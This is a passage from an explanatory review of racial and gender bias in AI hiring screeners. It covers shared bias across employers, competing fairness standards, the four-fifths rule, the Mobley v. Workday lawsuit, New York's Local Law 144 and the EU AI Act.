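A bias shared across employers can do more harm than the same average bias spread across separate employers, because the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly. Suppose each employer rejects 75% of White applicants and 77% of Black applicants, and everyone applies for 20 jobs. The table shows how many people would get no callbacks.

| | White applicants with no callback | Black applicants with no callback | Difference |
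|---|---|---|---|
| Employers decide independently | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| All use one model that always gives the same answer | 75% | 77% | 2 points |

The average number of callbacks is the same in both rows, about five for White applicants and 4.6 for Black applicants. Nearly everyone gets at least one callback when employers decide independently, but when they all use one model, three-quarters of applicants get none and the racial gap in the share who get none is nine times as large. Results for real employers would fall somewhere in between, since they would give the model different job descriptions and use different cut-offs.

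Applicants also lose the chance to avoid biased employers. If a fifth of companies had a ten-point gap and the rest had none, the average would still be two points, but Black applicants who knew which companies were biased could avoid the gap by applying elsewhere.

On the other hand, a shared bias is easier to find and fix. Kline and colleagues needed about 84,000 applications to identify 23 discriminating companies, and each would have to change its own practices. A developer that found the same bias in a widely used model could correct it for every customer at once, though a careless update could spread a new bias just as quickly. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that check whether different companies' tools share the same biases, since no employer can see this in its own results.

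### No difference, or no worse than people?

Gao and colleagues apply the strictest standard, under which a screener fails if it systematically favours any group. A name doesn't indicate whether someone can do the job, so any effect of race or gender is an error. A model is also easier to retrain than thousands of recruiters. Under this standard, a company can't excuse its tool by pointing to how badly others behave.

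No audit can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so the standard needs a tolerance. Suppose a regulator required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within half a point of zero. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4-mini would pass because its interval runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black names to 0.21 in favour of White names. GPT-oss-120b would fail because its interval reaches 0.61 points in favour of Black names, even though its measured gap of 0.16 points is almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's. A rule that failed only models with statistically significant gaps would let a developer pass by running an audit too small to detect a gap.

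The alternative is to require that a tool be no more biased than the people it replaces. The strongest argument for this standard is that rejecting a less biased tool harms applicants without treating anyone more fairly. If a company rejects a tool with a one-point gap and keeps recruiters with a four-point gap, three more Black applicants out of every 100 lose a callback.

But this standard treats discrimination as acceptable if it is common enough. It also varies by employer, so the same tool could pass at a car dealer and fail at a bank. A vendor could choose the most biased benchmark available. Comparing a tool with the average employer also does not account for the effects of many companies using the same tool.

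The two standards are most useful for different decisions. An employer deciding what to use next month must choose among existing options, and comparing the model with its recruiters shows which would do less harm. A developer deciding whether to keep working on a model should aim for no difference between groups, because being less biased than the average recruiter doesn't justify the bias that remains.

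### The four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Kline and colleagues write that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has committed disparate treatment, whatever the motive. They think it is unclear whether a résumé experiment alone could win such a case. Under their reading of the law, an employer is not excused for being less biased than others.

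The four-fifths rule is a rough test for disparate impact. It flags any group selected less than 80% as often as the most selected group. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026).

The company whose tool called back 10.5% of men and 8.5% of women would just pass the four-fifths rule, since $8.5/10.5=0.81$. If the tool had called back 8.3% of women, the ratio would be 0.79 and it would fail. The large employers would pass easily on race, at $23.0/25.1=0.92$, even though the experiment left almost no doubt that they treated Black and White names differently. GPT-3.5-turbo would pass at 0.98.

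A tool can pass while treating identical applicants differently because the rule tolerates differences of up to a fifth. How much bias that allows depends on how many applicants the tool accepts:

| Callback rate, favoured group | Lowest passing rate, other group | Bias that would produce this, as a shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.11 |

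A tool could reject 10% of one group and 28% of the other and still pass, even though its bias would be about ten times that of the large employers.

The rule also usually applies to real applicants, and differences in their qualifications can hide a bias. Suppose 24% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a job meet its requirements. A tool that calls back every qualified man but only four in five qualified women selects 24% of each group. Its ratio is 1.0, although a fifth of the qualified women lost a callback because of their sex. Differences in qualifications can also make an unbiased process look biased. The warehouse that required a forklift licence would fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.5.

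The result can also depend on the cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues calculated these ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants for teaching jobs. Selecting only those with the top rating favoured Black and Hispanic applicants, including the next rating down favoured White applicants, and including the one below that made the groups nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but an employer could still change the result by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

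Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied the four-fifths ratio to fictitious applicants. They changed details such as gender, age and language on otherwise identical résumés and checked who stayed on the shortlist. This removes differences in qualifications, but a tolerance of one fifth is generous when the applicants are equally qualified. In their example, the share who stayed on the shortlist was within tolerance for every group, but a measure of how far applicants moved in the ranking gave borderline results.

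### What the courts and regulators require

The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software flags signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

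Workday and the applicants are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed collectively, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article based on court filings, Workday asked the judge on November 10, 2026 to stop the age claim from proceeding collectively and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

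Workday says that two different firms built the three features at issue, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that Workday made none of the hiring decisions. If customers' settings greatly change the results, one audit can't describe the product, and an employer needs a test of its own configuration. If the same bias appears under most settings, the harm could be widespread, since more than 11,500 organisations use the software.

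A name-swapping audit would also miss some of what the plaintiffs allege. If software marks down employment gaps, it does so whatever name is on the résumé. To test the disability claim, an auditor would have to compare scores for the same résumé with and without the gap, then check whether gaps predict job performance.

New York City regulates hiring tools more directly through Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of tools that classify or recommend applicants, and to publish each group's impact ratio. In their 2024 review, Gaebler and colleagues noted that the law required no action when an audit found a disparity and let employers decide whether the law covered them. Employers published only 19 audits in the law's first six months. If employers also published the results of a correspondence test, applicants could see whether the tool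 treats identical résumés alike.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. It allows them but requires formal checks that they comply with the law, as well as continued monitoring. These requirements take effect in stages, so employers need to check which ones already apply. The high-risk classification doesn't by itself determine how large a callback gap is acceptable.

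### Whether one bias can offset another

Most recent models with a clear racial gap favour Black names, while American employers tend to favour White ones. Suppose half of a city's employers behave like the large employers and half use Llama, and all of them call back 24% of applicants. The large employers' 2.1-point gap in favour of White applicants nearly cancels Llama's 2.4-point gap in favour of Black applicants, so Black and White applicants who apply equally to both kinds of employer are called back at almost the same rate. If the employers using Llama switched to an unbiased tool, Black applicants would be behind again, so Llama's bias does some good in the view of someone who cares about groups' overall chances.

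The case for an offset is stronger if we also count bias after the callback. In the experiments that Quillian and colleagues pooled, a tool would have to call back minority applicants 1.6 times as often as majority applicants to make up for bias at later stages. Llama called back Black applicants only 1.07 times as often as White applicants. An applicant who lost work experience to earlier discrimination may also be more capable than the résumé suggests, so a small advantage could make the tool's judgments more accurate, though nobody has shown that any model's preference is the right size for this.

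The main objection is that gains for one person don't compensate another. A White applicant whom Llama rejects because of their name hasn't necessarily gained anything from other employers' bias, and a Black applicant rejected by a biased car dealer may never apply to a company that uses Llama. American law follows a similar principle. Its ban on sex discrimination, for example, protects men as well as women. Kline and colleagues describe a federal case against a retail chain whose employees had told a man that the chain did not consider men for sales jobs.

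Even people who support preferences for disadvantaged groups have reason to distrust one that a model has by accident. It applies whether or not an employer's interviewers are biased, and it may miss people who need it, such as the Black men whom most of An and colleagues' models marked down. An employer that gets a preference from a model also can't reliably decide its size, explain it to applicants or check that it is legal, as it could with a preference it adopted deliberately, because the next version of the model or a reworded prompt may remove or reverse it.
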